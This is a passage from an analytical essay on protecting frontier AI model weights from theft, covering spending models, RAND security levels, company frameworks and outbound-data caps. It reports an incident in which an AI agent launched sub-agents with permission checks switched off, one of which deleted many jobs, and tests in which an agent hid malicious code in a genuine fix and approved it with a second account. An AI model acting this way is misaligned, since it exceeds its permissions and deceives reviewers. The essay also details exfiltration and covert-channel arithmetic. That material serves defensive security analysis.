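The model has weaknesses as a guide to weight theft. The 37% limit depends on the shape of the curve, and economists have shown that without one of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, the best level of spending can rise to the entire expected loss. Security against a state may well follow such a curve, because a company that closes nine of ten ways in may achieve little against an attacker who can find the tenth. The model also assumes that attackers don't react to the potential gain or to the firm's defences, whereas an intelligence agency puts more people on a more valuable target. Economists who model the attacker as an opponent have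 found cases in which the defender should spend substantially more.

A more serious limitation is that the model compares only levels of spending and assumes the firm will keep the information. At the best level of spending in the $100 billion case, theft still costs society about $2.7 billion a year in expectation, half in security spending and half in remaining risk. If the new AI model is worth less than that to the world, it should be delayed or not trained. Gordon and Loeb found that extremely vulnerable information may cost an ordinary firm so much to protect that it does better to concentrate on information of middling vulnerability. A firm can reasonably leave a very vulnerable customer list as it is, but the owner of a file that could do $100 billion of harm to other people would have to find another solution.

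### Whose loss counts

The gap between 6.3% and 1.4% comes entirely from external harm, which is also why Larkfield would decline a safeguard that was worth buying for society as a whole. If its managers stop spending at $216 million, they leave other people with an expected loss of about $6 billion a year. Spending another $1.1 billion would reduce the total expected loss by $4.9 billion.

Economists have long known that this happens in cybersecurity. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that because cyberattacks also harm outsiders, private firms may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) notes that the loss in the original model is the firm's own, so a company can follow the model exactly and still accept far too much risk on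 everyone else's behalf. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), Gordon and Loeb's own school, summed up the model as showing that firms should generally spend only a small fraction of the expected loss. Larkfield's managers could quote that advice to defend a budget of $216 million, although 7% of society's expected loss is six times as much money as 22% of their own.

The Bank of Canada paper *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024) models firms whose security investment protects both themselves and their clients. The clients cannot see how much a firm invests, and firms end up investing too little. In the model, a regulator can correct this equally well by requiring a minimum investment or by making firms bear the losses that attacks cause their clients.

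They would be less equally effective for model weights. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, so a company worth $30 billion has no more reason to prevent $100 billion of harm than $30 billion. The victims would also include people who had never dealt with the company and might be unable to trace an attack to a stolen model. A binding limit on the probability of theft, which is closer to the Bank of Canada paper's minimum investment, does not require anyone to identify the victims or collect damages afterwards.

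### The objection that the number is false precision

Critics reply that a figure such as 1.4% suggests knowledge nobody has. Koessler and colleagues say the main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable, because there have been few past incidents to learn from. Campos and colleagues admit that links such as the one between SL3 and a 1% yearly risk are still hard to establish.

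A company can decide how much risk of theft to accept even if nobody can estimate that risk precisely. Larkfield's board can set a limit of 2% a year while its assessors' estimates still range from 1% to 10%. Since most of that range lies above 2%, the company has not shown that it meets its limit, and it must either improve its defences or narrow the estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety the more serious and irreversible the harm, which for stolen weights would mean comparing the limit with the upper end of the range.

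A more troubling version of the objection is that a company that must stay below 2% has a motive to produce an estimate of 1.9%, and uncertainty makes such an estimate easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and giving different people different steps to estimate. One assessor might put the chance that attackers get into Larkfield's network at 30%, another the chance that they then reach the weight servers at 20%, and a third the chance that they then copy the file unnoticed at 25%. The product is 1.5%, and none of the three would have known what answer the company needed. The third assessor would have to remember that attackers who had got that far were probably very skilled.

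Even so, Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to base decisions on risk estimates alone for now. They would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, with the risk threshold as one consideration in setting them. If an estimate crossed the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could then veto the decision. Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis, which they consider poorly suited to dangerous and highly uncertain activities, partly because it struggles with harms that nobody can put a price on. That is a good reason not to take an accepted probability straight from the Gordon-Loeb formula, which is more useful for exposing inconsistencies, such as when a company publicly warns of catastrophe but budgets for a loss of $5 billion.

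### The objection that the company picks the loss figure

The other common objection is that a company can get any answer it likes by choosing its estimate of the loss. Larkfield can justify accepting a 6.3% probability of theft with one estimate but only 1.4% with another.

The objection is right about who should choose, but the exact figure matters less than it implies. In Larkfield's case the accepted probability depends on the square root of the loss, so a fourfold error in the loss produces only a twofold error in the probability. If reasonable estimates of the total harm range from $50 billion to $200 billion, a budget of $1.3 billion would cost society, in spending and expected harm together, at most about 7% more than the best possible budget at either end of that range. Leaving out external harm altogether would be a larger error.

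The result is far more sensitive to whether the defences work. If Larkfield's engineers are wrong about *a* by a factor of ten, the same $1.3 billion leaves a theft probability of 8.7%. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend most of it testing the safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the accepted level, since the harm falls largely on the public, and that companies should set one only if regulators do not. Neither could do the calculation alone, because the company knows what its model can do and how it guards the weights, while the government knows more about which foreign services are trying to steal them and how well the country could cope with a theft. A regulator could fix the accepted probability, or the loss that every company must assume in its calculation, and let each company show how it would comply. The regulator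 would then have to check the companies' estimates, and perhaps make its own, which takes expertise that few governments have.

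## The case for security levels without a number

A government that cannot estimate the probability of theft can still ask which attackers a company's defences should stop, and send inspectors to check whether those defences exist. RAND designed its five security levels to help companies and outsiders discuss these questions. For each level, it listed measures that should usually stop the matching class of attacker, but gave no probability.

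### What each level requires

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. Its researchers used the experts' feasibility scores to assign each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it blocks. They then revised the lists of defences with the experts over several rounds. A company at any level must also have all the defences listed for the levels below it.

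| Level | Claim for the system, with RAND's hedge | Some measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" amateur attempts | A second login step besides the password; logs of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" opportunistic efforts by professionals | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; mandatory security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Staff use the weights only through an interface that hinders copying; several people approve sensitive access; a programme to detect insider threats |
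| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; chips that shield the weights even while the model runs; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states | A storage network cut off from the outside; supervised access for everyone; parts and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

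RAND defines its first four security levels by what a system can "likely" do. It defines SL5, the highest, by a weaker standard, which is what someone could plausibly claim about the system. A company could therefore reach SL5 while qualified experts still doubted that its system would keep a superpower out.

SL1 and SL2 mostly require buying good commercial products and using them without gaps. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counted them among the biggest risks at that level. SL3 is designed for an attacker who already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through an undiscovered software flaw, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. At SL4 the company no longer relies on software alone at the most critical points and builds protections into hardware, which may require changing how it sets up its data centres. RAND also asked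 for more independent layers of defence at each step, from two at SL3 to eight at SL5.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, mainly because models are hard to protect while in use. A company could keep stored weights on a sealed network, but a model that answers customers needs an outside connection, and RAND knew of no off-the-shelf way to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommended developing devices that would run a model without releasing its weights, similar to the hardware modules that banks use to guard encryption keys. RAND had left out measures that required novel research, so the obstacle was mainly engineering, but it expected some of the work to take years and to need help from national security agencies.

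### The tolerance inside a level

A company that settles for SL3 accepts the risk from every attacker above OC3, plus whatever share of OC3 attacks still succeeds. RAND didn't say how large that share may be, because it never defined "likely". US intelligence agencies had the same problem in their own reports and defined the word as a 55% to 80% chance.

Suppose that five OC4 operations a year target a company at SL4, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The yearly chance of theft then varies enormously with the meaning of one word:

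| Chance that the defences stop one operation | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| 55% | 95% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 5% |

Under the intelligence agencies' definition of "likely", a company could meet SL4 and still probably lose its weights within the year. But RAND's "likely" could also express uncertainty about the system as a whole. For example, there might be an 80% chance that the defences can stop nearly every operation, and a 20% chance that they contain a flaw any competent state would find. The yearly chance of theft would then stay near 20% no matter how many operations the company faced. Two experts could therefore agree that a company had reached SL4 while one put the yearly chance of theft at 20% and the other at 67%.

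Most of the risk may come from attackers that a security level doesn't cover. Suppose Larkfield reaches SL3 and its chance of losing the weights to an OC3 attacker falls to 2% a year. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance each year that a state mounts an OC4 operation against the company, and that half of such operations would succeed. States then add a 15% chance of theft, for a total of nearly 17%. Stopping every criminal and insider would only reduce that to 15%.

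### What companies have promised

Anthropic gives the clearest account of whom it does not expect to stop. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that it protects its stronger models against "most non-state attackers", such as cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. As in its 2025 policy, it excluded from this protection capable states and insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. It calls these insiders "sophisticated insiders", which is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. Readers have disputed whether the definition also covers people at partner companies who can reach the machines.

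Anthropic's standard is weaker than RAND's SL3 on insiders, whom SL3 covers, but stricter on other points. For example, Anthropic lets only approved software run on employees' devices, which resembles a measure RAND placed at SL4. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept both exclusions in its next report and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently met the higher standard.

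Anthropic has never said how much risk remains. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The version that took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026) consists largely of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and rules for regular risk reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks of AI "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small".

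OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists security practices for models with "High" capability, such as layered defences, restricted access and outside audits, but does not specify which attackers they should stop. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company's actual precautions seem to go further than the list. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* described internal systems that stay offline unless someone approves a connection, projects that staff may discuss only with cleared colleagues, and biometric access controls.

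The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for a model that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. Google's real defences may well be stronger. But taken literally, SL2 would protect a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon from opportunistic hackers, with no assurance against criminal syndicates, insiders or states.

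Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 was even vaguer. For models with the most dangerous abilities, Meta promised to restrict access to a few experts and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Under this standard, Meta can accept more risk when reducing it costs more, and outsiders cannot tell how much more it has accepted.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write down a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, so the company judges whether to expect attacks by a state. Models less capable than one already free to download are exempt. Anthropic signed the Code, but its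 own standard covers only unsophisticated insiders, so whether it complies may depend on how strictly the EU's AI Office interprets "insider".

None of the frameworks that SaferAI reviewed in 2025 stated a probability of theft, and Anthropic's 2026 description of its weight security doesn't either.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. According to a summary by the Greek news site Protothema, both companies could withstand conventional cyberattacks but remained vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

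Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what China's abilities call for (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

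Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment, and that protecting the strongest models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. *חשש בארה"ב*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, noted that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

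The public learned little about Anthropic from the rating, because the company's own reports had already excluded states and well-placed insiders. It learned more about OpenAI, whose framework names no attackers. But "slightly below SL3" could describe a company that lacks one minor measure or a company with no effective defence against its own staff. Larkfield, with its twelve unsearched technicians, might get the same label as a company that merely updates its software too slowly.

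### What the higher levels cost

RAND expected the burden of security to rise steeply, and its experts argued most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights could never be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. SL4 requires giving up far more convenience than SL3. At SL5 a company must put security ahead of keeping its service running, even if that means refusing to plug an outside device into the sealed network to fix an urgent fault. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow development.

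Anthropic has described some of what it gave up to improve security. In April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly through heavy use of AI agents and partly because its newest model, Mythos, had become worth stealing for well-resourced attackers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for security work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Through this effort, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity.

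If the assessments behind the *Financial Times* story were made after that effort, months of work by a large part of the company brought its security no higher than SL3.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in the autumn Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, having already moved dozens, and built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models, IANS reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei said the training delay would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He described the delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

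Part of the six weeks went to work on the models' behaviour, so the figure overstates the time spent on weight security. Still, six weeks is a long time in this industry. Amodei put the usual American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that.

### What an inspector can check

The best argument for security levels is that they set requirements an auditor can check, such as whether an employee can copy the weights to a laptop or whether a second person has to approve access. An auditor with enough access can check these within weeks, and a company that fails knows what to fix. A claim that the probability of theft is 2% a year is much harder to check, because a year without a known theft is compatible with a probability of 2% or 20%, or with a theft that nobody detected.

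Levels also give outsiders a common scale. In recent years, many general cybersecurity frameworks have started letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND considered that reasonable when a company's own money is at stake. But when a theft would harm the public, two companies could both describe their security as robust and mean very different things. The *Financial Times* could rate two rival companies in a few words because everyone involved was using the same scale.

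Security levels also avoid false precision about the most capable attackers. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If one expert put the chance of theft by a determined superpower at 5% and another at 95%, the average would be 50%, which neither believes.

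That disagreement also weakens the levels. RAND based its list of SL4 measures on the opinions of the same divided experts, so even if an inspector confirms that every item is in place, it is still a matter of opinion whether the measures would stop a state.

### Levels on paper

RAND warned that a prescriptive scheme can lead a company to focus on a standard list instead of its particular weaknesses. It described its own lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", meant to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security does not protect a company's weights if a thief can take a forgotten spare copy.

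Some items are also hard to judge from the outside. An "insider threat program" may be a skilled team with access to the right records, or a training video that staff watch once a year. *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how a developer might write up its policies, drawing mainly on the EU Code. METR warned that it did not consider the sample state of the art, so a company could adopt it nearly word for word and still lag behind best practice.

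An incident at Anthropic shows how far practice can drift from a written control. According to rud.is's account of the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic noticed the problem because the jobs were missing. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of its sensitive clusters.

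By February, Anthropic had already tried to align its programme broadly with established security standards. Mathur said that by the end of November it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many may have been trivial, and Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. That suggests companies can follow recognised standards for years while thousands of flaws go unnoticed. Outsiders would struggle to find the important ones. The August report lists ten main controls on access to the weights, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which.

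A level can also stay the same while the risk it permits grows. In August, Anthropic gave three reasons to expect this: new data centres come from suppliers whose security varies, AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature, and blocking legitimate ways of copying a model, such as distillation, makes theft more attractive. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 support the concern about attackers. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with their usual safeguards off, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source program, then used a second account to approve its own change, a crude version of the method behind the SolarWinds intrusion. If an individual hacker with OC2's $10,000 budget can soon run many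 such agents, defences that met SL2 in 2024 will stop a smaller share of OC2 attacks than before.

The lack of a number matters most when a company has to decide whether a higher level is worth the sacrifice. For example, if Anthropic's six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of the American lead, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, then judged by the lead alone the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of such a theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points. Protection for later models, and the other harm a thief could do, would lower that threshold considerably. But a board that learns its company has moved from just below SL3 to SL3 still can't tell whether the chance has fallen by one point or by thirty.

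A regulator could keep the levels and give the hedge a numerical meaning, as the intelligence agencies did. SL3 might then mean at least a 95% chance that no OC3 operation succeeds within a year. Inspectors could still work from a list of measures, and later thefts could count as evidence against a company's claim to have reached SL3. Experts would have to supply the figure, and RAND's experts came much closer to agreement about criminals than about states, which account for most of the risk in the Larkfield example.

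## The case for tolerating small leaks while blocking full theft

A theft probability has to cover every route to the weights, including routes nobody has thought of. A leakage rate is easier to estimate because it describes one connection, whose capacity engineers can measure and limit. The US Defense Department took this approach in the 1980s for computers that handled classified information. It accepted that they would always leak a little and specified how fast a leak had to be to matter.

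Some researchers want AI companies to treat weights in a similar way, by limiting the flow of data out of their servers so strictly that copying a whole model would take years.

### The Orange Book

The Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and made it a department-wide standard in 1985. It graded computer systems on how well they kept classified information from users without clearance, and for the higher grades the manufacturer had to look for covert channels. A covert channel passes information, against the system's rules, through something that nobody designed for communication. For example, a program that can read secret files might slow the computer down and speed it up again in a pattern that a program without clearance reads as ones and zeros.

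The department gave its figures in a section of the Orange Book called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It classed any channel faster than 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as an ordinary device printed text. Channels slower than 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. The department wanted administrators to be able to audit any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second, so that they could detect serious leaks and deal with them.

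Some leakage was accepted because slow covert channels were built deep into the design of shared computers, and narrowing them often slowed the machine for its legitimate users. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the National Computer Security Center's official handbook to the rule, reports that blurring the computer's clock, so that programs could not time each other accurately, reduced performance by 5–6% on one system. It also reports that running decoy programs could slow a typical channel by up to about 75%, but took computing power away from real work.

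Moskowitz and Kang (1994), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, went further in *Covert Channels*, arguing that nobody could ever remove covert channels completely from a practical high-security system. They give the example of a payroll database in which the hours worked are unclassified and the pay is secret. The unclassified program has to reset the hours every week, but only after the secret program has read them. The secret program could send an acknowledgement when it has finished, but it could then leak information by sending it early or late. Without acknowledgements, the hours may be erased before the pay is calculated. They wrote that a designer wants security without ending up with a "secure brick".

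An AI company that sells access to a model faces a simpler version of the same problem, because an attacker who controls the servers can try to hide stolen data in the answers sent to customers.

### Why a large file suits a cap

The 1993 guide said that the Orange Book's figures were "not justified based on any specific policy" and that the right limit depended on what the computer held. Its example was a system that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite photographs at a time. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the speed that the Orange Book called high, would take about 200 seconds to leak one photograph. A spy who used it for an hour would get 18 photographs, less than 0.2% of the collection, and would probably show up in the audit records long before getting much more. The guide concluded that a limit of 10,000 bits per second or even higher would be acceptable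 for this system.

Model weights are an extreme case of the satellite photographs, because a thief usually needs nearly all of a very large file. The time needed to copy it is

time to copy = file size / (cap × share of the cap that the attacker can use)

where the cap is the most data per second that can leave the systems holding the weights. A 2-terabyte file, slightly larger than the download of Kimi K3, is 16 trillion bits. If the attacker can use the whole cap, copying it takes 185 days at one megabit per second and 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second. If the attacker can use only a tenth of the cap, because customers' answers take up the rest, these times rise to about five years and 44 hours.

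Unlike most other defences, a cap on outbound data still works after attackers have taken over every server behind it, provided that they cannot change the device that enforces it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, whatever method they used. The company therefore doesn't have to estimate how skilled its attackers are, which was the hardest part of stating a theft probability.

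A company that caps outbound traffic has to decide how long copying the weights should take. A sensible minimum is the longest time an intruder might go unnoticed. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about 14 months. At a cap of about 435 kilobits per second, an intruder using the entire allowance would need that long to copy a 2-terabyte file. A tenfold margin would lower the cap to about 43 kilobits per second.

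According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), attackers can also shrink a model before copying it, so the formula should use the file size of the smallest version still worth stealing.

### The small-secret problem

At the Orange Book's acceptable rate of 1 bit per second, a 2-terabyte file would take about half a million years to leak. But a 256-bit encryption key, a common length for keys that protect stored files, would leak in a little over four minutes.

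| Leakage rate | Time to leak a 2-terabyte weight file | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 5 million years | 43 minutes |
| 1 bit per second | 507,000 years | 4 minutes |
| 100 bits per second | 5,070 years | 2.6 seconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 2.6 milliseconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.26 milliseconds |

The 1993 guide described the same problem for 64-bit keys used throughout an eight-hour login session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough that the Orange Book did not require auditing it, could leak such a key in less than 11 minutes. The guide suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system, so that each key would expire before a spy had all of it. The limit for the satellite photographs was five million times higher.

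Moskowitz and Kang showed that capacity, the usual measure of a channel, can miss such leaks altogether. Capacity is the number of bits per unit of time that a channel can carry in the long run. They imagined a channel that takes one clock tick to send the first bit, two to send the second, four to send the third, and so on, doubling each time. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, and the capacity is exactly zero. Yet a spy can use it to send a four-bit message without errors in 15 ticks.

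They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies the message's length in bits, the time it takes to leak, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. An organisation might tolerate a 10-bit message that takes a week to leak but not one that takes a second. Fidelity matters for encryption keys because a thief who has all but 20 of a key's 256 bits can find the rest by trying about a million combinations. A criterion for keys should therefore treat the key as compromised long before all of it has leaked.

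By this criterion, a cap cannot protect a company's keys. To keep a 256-bit key from leaking within a year, the company would have to let out less than one bit every 34 hours, which is too slow for any service to answer customers. Monitoring isn't enough either. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that checking a model's answers can limit leaks through them but cannot stop them. Their tests failed to detect some very slow leaks, perhaps too slow for stealing weights but fast enough for a small secret.

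A stolen key can turn a harmless theft into a full one. RAND reported that many experts think side channels, such as a computer's electrical emissions, carry too little data to feasibly leak whole weights. But a side channel could leak the key that decrypts the weights, or a key that lets an intruder log in as someone with access to them.

Larkfield, the invented company, caps its network at 100 kilobits per second and now encrypts its drives, including the old ones that go to the recycler. Suppose an intruder on its network sends out the 256-bit encryption key, which takes a few milliseconds even under the cap. An accomplice at the recycler can then read the weights from a discarded drive. Larkfield's managers may have thought of the cap and the encryption as two separate defences, but the encryption depends on a key far too small for the cap to stop.

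Replacing keys often would help less than it did in the 1993 example. A new key protects new copies of the file, but a thief who already has an encrypted drive needs only the old key. A better defence is to keep keys where ordinary software cannot read them. The SL5 Standard drafted by Thiergart and colleagues requires each AI chip that handles the most sensitive weights to store its keys in a dedicated component that the computer around it cannot reach. A leakage rate that is safe for weights is therefore acceptable only with a much stricter rule for keys, which can't itself be a rate.

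### Fitting a service under the cap

A company can set a low upload limit only if its legitimate traffic fits under it. Ryan Greenblatt argued that it might in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He expected that a developer's best model would probably not generate vastly more tokens in its lifetime than it had parameters, because if customers wanted far more output than that, the developer would do better to spend the money on training a larger model. Most of the tokens a model processes are also input, which never has to leave the data centre. Greenblatt acknowledged that the argument is weaker for cheap models built for mass use, which may generate many times more tokens than they have parameters.

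He then suggested ways to shrink the traffic that remains. The most important uses two data centres. The strong model runs in the inner one and writes the answers. The outer one serves customers and holds a weaker model trained to imitate the strong one. Theft of the weaker model would matter much less. The inner data centre sends only the information that the weaker model needs to reconstruct each answer, so words that the weaker model would have predicted need almost no data.

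Greenblatt hoped for a hundredfold reduction, to about 0.1 bits per token. His colleague Fabien Roger tested the method on small models and got below one bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

Suppose Larkfield's strongest model generates 10 billion tokens a day, spread evenly. If each token takes 16 bits to send, Larkfield has to set its cap at about 1.9 megabits per second to deliver the answers, and an attacker who could use all of that capacity would have a 2-terabyte file in 100 days. If Larkfield compressed its answers to one bit per token, it could lower the cap to 116 kilobits per second, and the same theft would take 4.4 years. Compression would be one of its least disruptive security measures, because customers would notice little except perhaps a slight delay.

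Greenblatt imagined GPT-6 writing a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would total about 10 terabytes, a tenth of the 100 terabytes he assumed for the model's weights, so no attacker could hide the whole model in them. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed size. Kimi K3's weights fit in less than two terabytes, and if GPT-6 were that small, the books would take up more data than five copies of the model.

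When the traffic is several times larger than the file, the cap no longer guarantees protection, which then depends on how much of the traffic an attacker can use. Greenblatt gave good reasons to think this share would be small. An attacker who invented many fake requests would have to keep them hidden for a long time, and one who altered real answers would tend to make them worse, which customers might notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends making fake requests harder to use by letting a message leave the server only if it answers an incoming request. Still, nobody has measured the share that a skilled state could use. A company that relies on a 1% figure is again guessing how good its attackers are, which a hard cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

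Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could take the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without that guarantee. He added that he was not a security expert and didn't fully understand how companies ran their models, so the odds are best read as one informed outsider's guess from 2024. The gap between the estimates is more informative than either figure, because it shows that he thought the proposal was more likely to supplement other defences than to replace them.

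*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a more restrictive design. A company would set stricter limits on its more capable models, and the strongest would give only short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write everything customers see. The company could then protect its best model tightly while still selling a service that produces a lot of text. The design would probably suit checking a proof, which may need only a few bits from the strongest model, better than writing a novel, which needs many more.

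A cap also does not stop some thefts. An intruder could stay inside the data centre and run the model there without the company's monitoring, which Greenblatt thought considerably less bad than losing the weights but still a serious problem. A technician could also carry out a drive. Greenblatt would guard against this with a building that has thick concrete walls, a single entrance and searches of everyone who leaves, with staff working in groups of five who watch each other. He thought that forcing thieves to come in person would be a big win. RAND gives this some support, noting that physical crime carries a higher risk of getting caught and often heavier penalties, but it also notes that capable groups can anonymously hire local criminals for simple break-ins.

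### Caps in practice

Anthropic announced its first limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections along with Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures, most of which, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights, are common in other industries. Anthropic justified the bandwidth limits with the same reasoning as Greenblatt, based on the size of the weights.

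These early controls seem to have worked largely as an alarm. Anthropic's systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough that copying the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network. The announcement included no figure for the limits, so outsiders could not work out how long a copy would take. Setting any limit also required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it said improved its ability to detect intrusions.

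In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose placing the systems that need direct access to the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a network that already has no outside connection. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how much data can leave per second, and this limit must hold even if nobody detects an attempted theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives under guard. These rules would make it very awkward to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may be infeasible. One speculative alternative is for each site to work alone and exchange results by courier once a day.

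To keep the limit low, companies would process results inside the enclave and send out only what others need. For example, they might remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send an experiment plan to a less capable model outside to carry out.

The draft leaves each company to set its own limit, based on the size of its model and its own view of the threat, so that theft is infeasible within "acceptable time scales". An appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. Two companies could therefore both comply while one allowed a full copy in a year and the other in a century. A regulator could prevent this by setting the same minimum copying time for every company. Each company could then calculate its own limit from the formula and recalculate it whenever its models or traffic changed.

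The rule also assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where this is false, they say, a company needs other controls. The assumption is least plausible for a popular public service and most plausible for their main case, a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, since much of the output can stay inside.

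That difference may explain part of a dispute that RAND recorded in 2024. The experts it interviewed had a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems with access to weights. Some called it an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. Both sides could be right about legitimate use if one had a research cluster in mind and the other a public chatbot. It is harder to explain in this way why some thought caps would not work. Caps don't stop the theft of small secrets or of drives carried out of the building, but the arithmetic shows that a cap that holds does prevent bulk copying over a network. It doesn't show whether caps hold against attackers who may have tampered with the hardware before the company bought it.

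### Tolerated access events

The same approach can apply to intrusions. A company may be able to accept the small loss from an access event, which stops short of the weights, if a hard block keeps the intruder from reaching the file.

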